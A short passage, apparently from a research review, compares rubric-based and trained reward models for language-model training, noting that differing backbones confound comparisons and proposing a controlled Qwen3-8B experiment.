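| Ordinary reward model and REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang | Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 14B | Yes |

The comparisons that use a single backbone test changes to either rubrics or trained weights, but don't compare the two methods. They are good evidence that the changes help, although OnlineRubrics and EvoRS also use another model to design them. The comparisons between rubrics and trained reward models use different backbones, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the backbone. A fairer test would give one copy of Qwen3-8B a rubric, fine-tune another on the preference pairs used to write that rubric, and train a policy against each until the policy's answers began to get worse.
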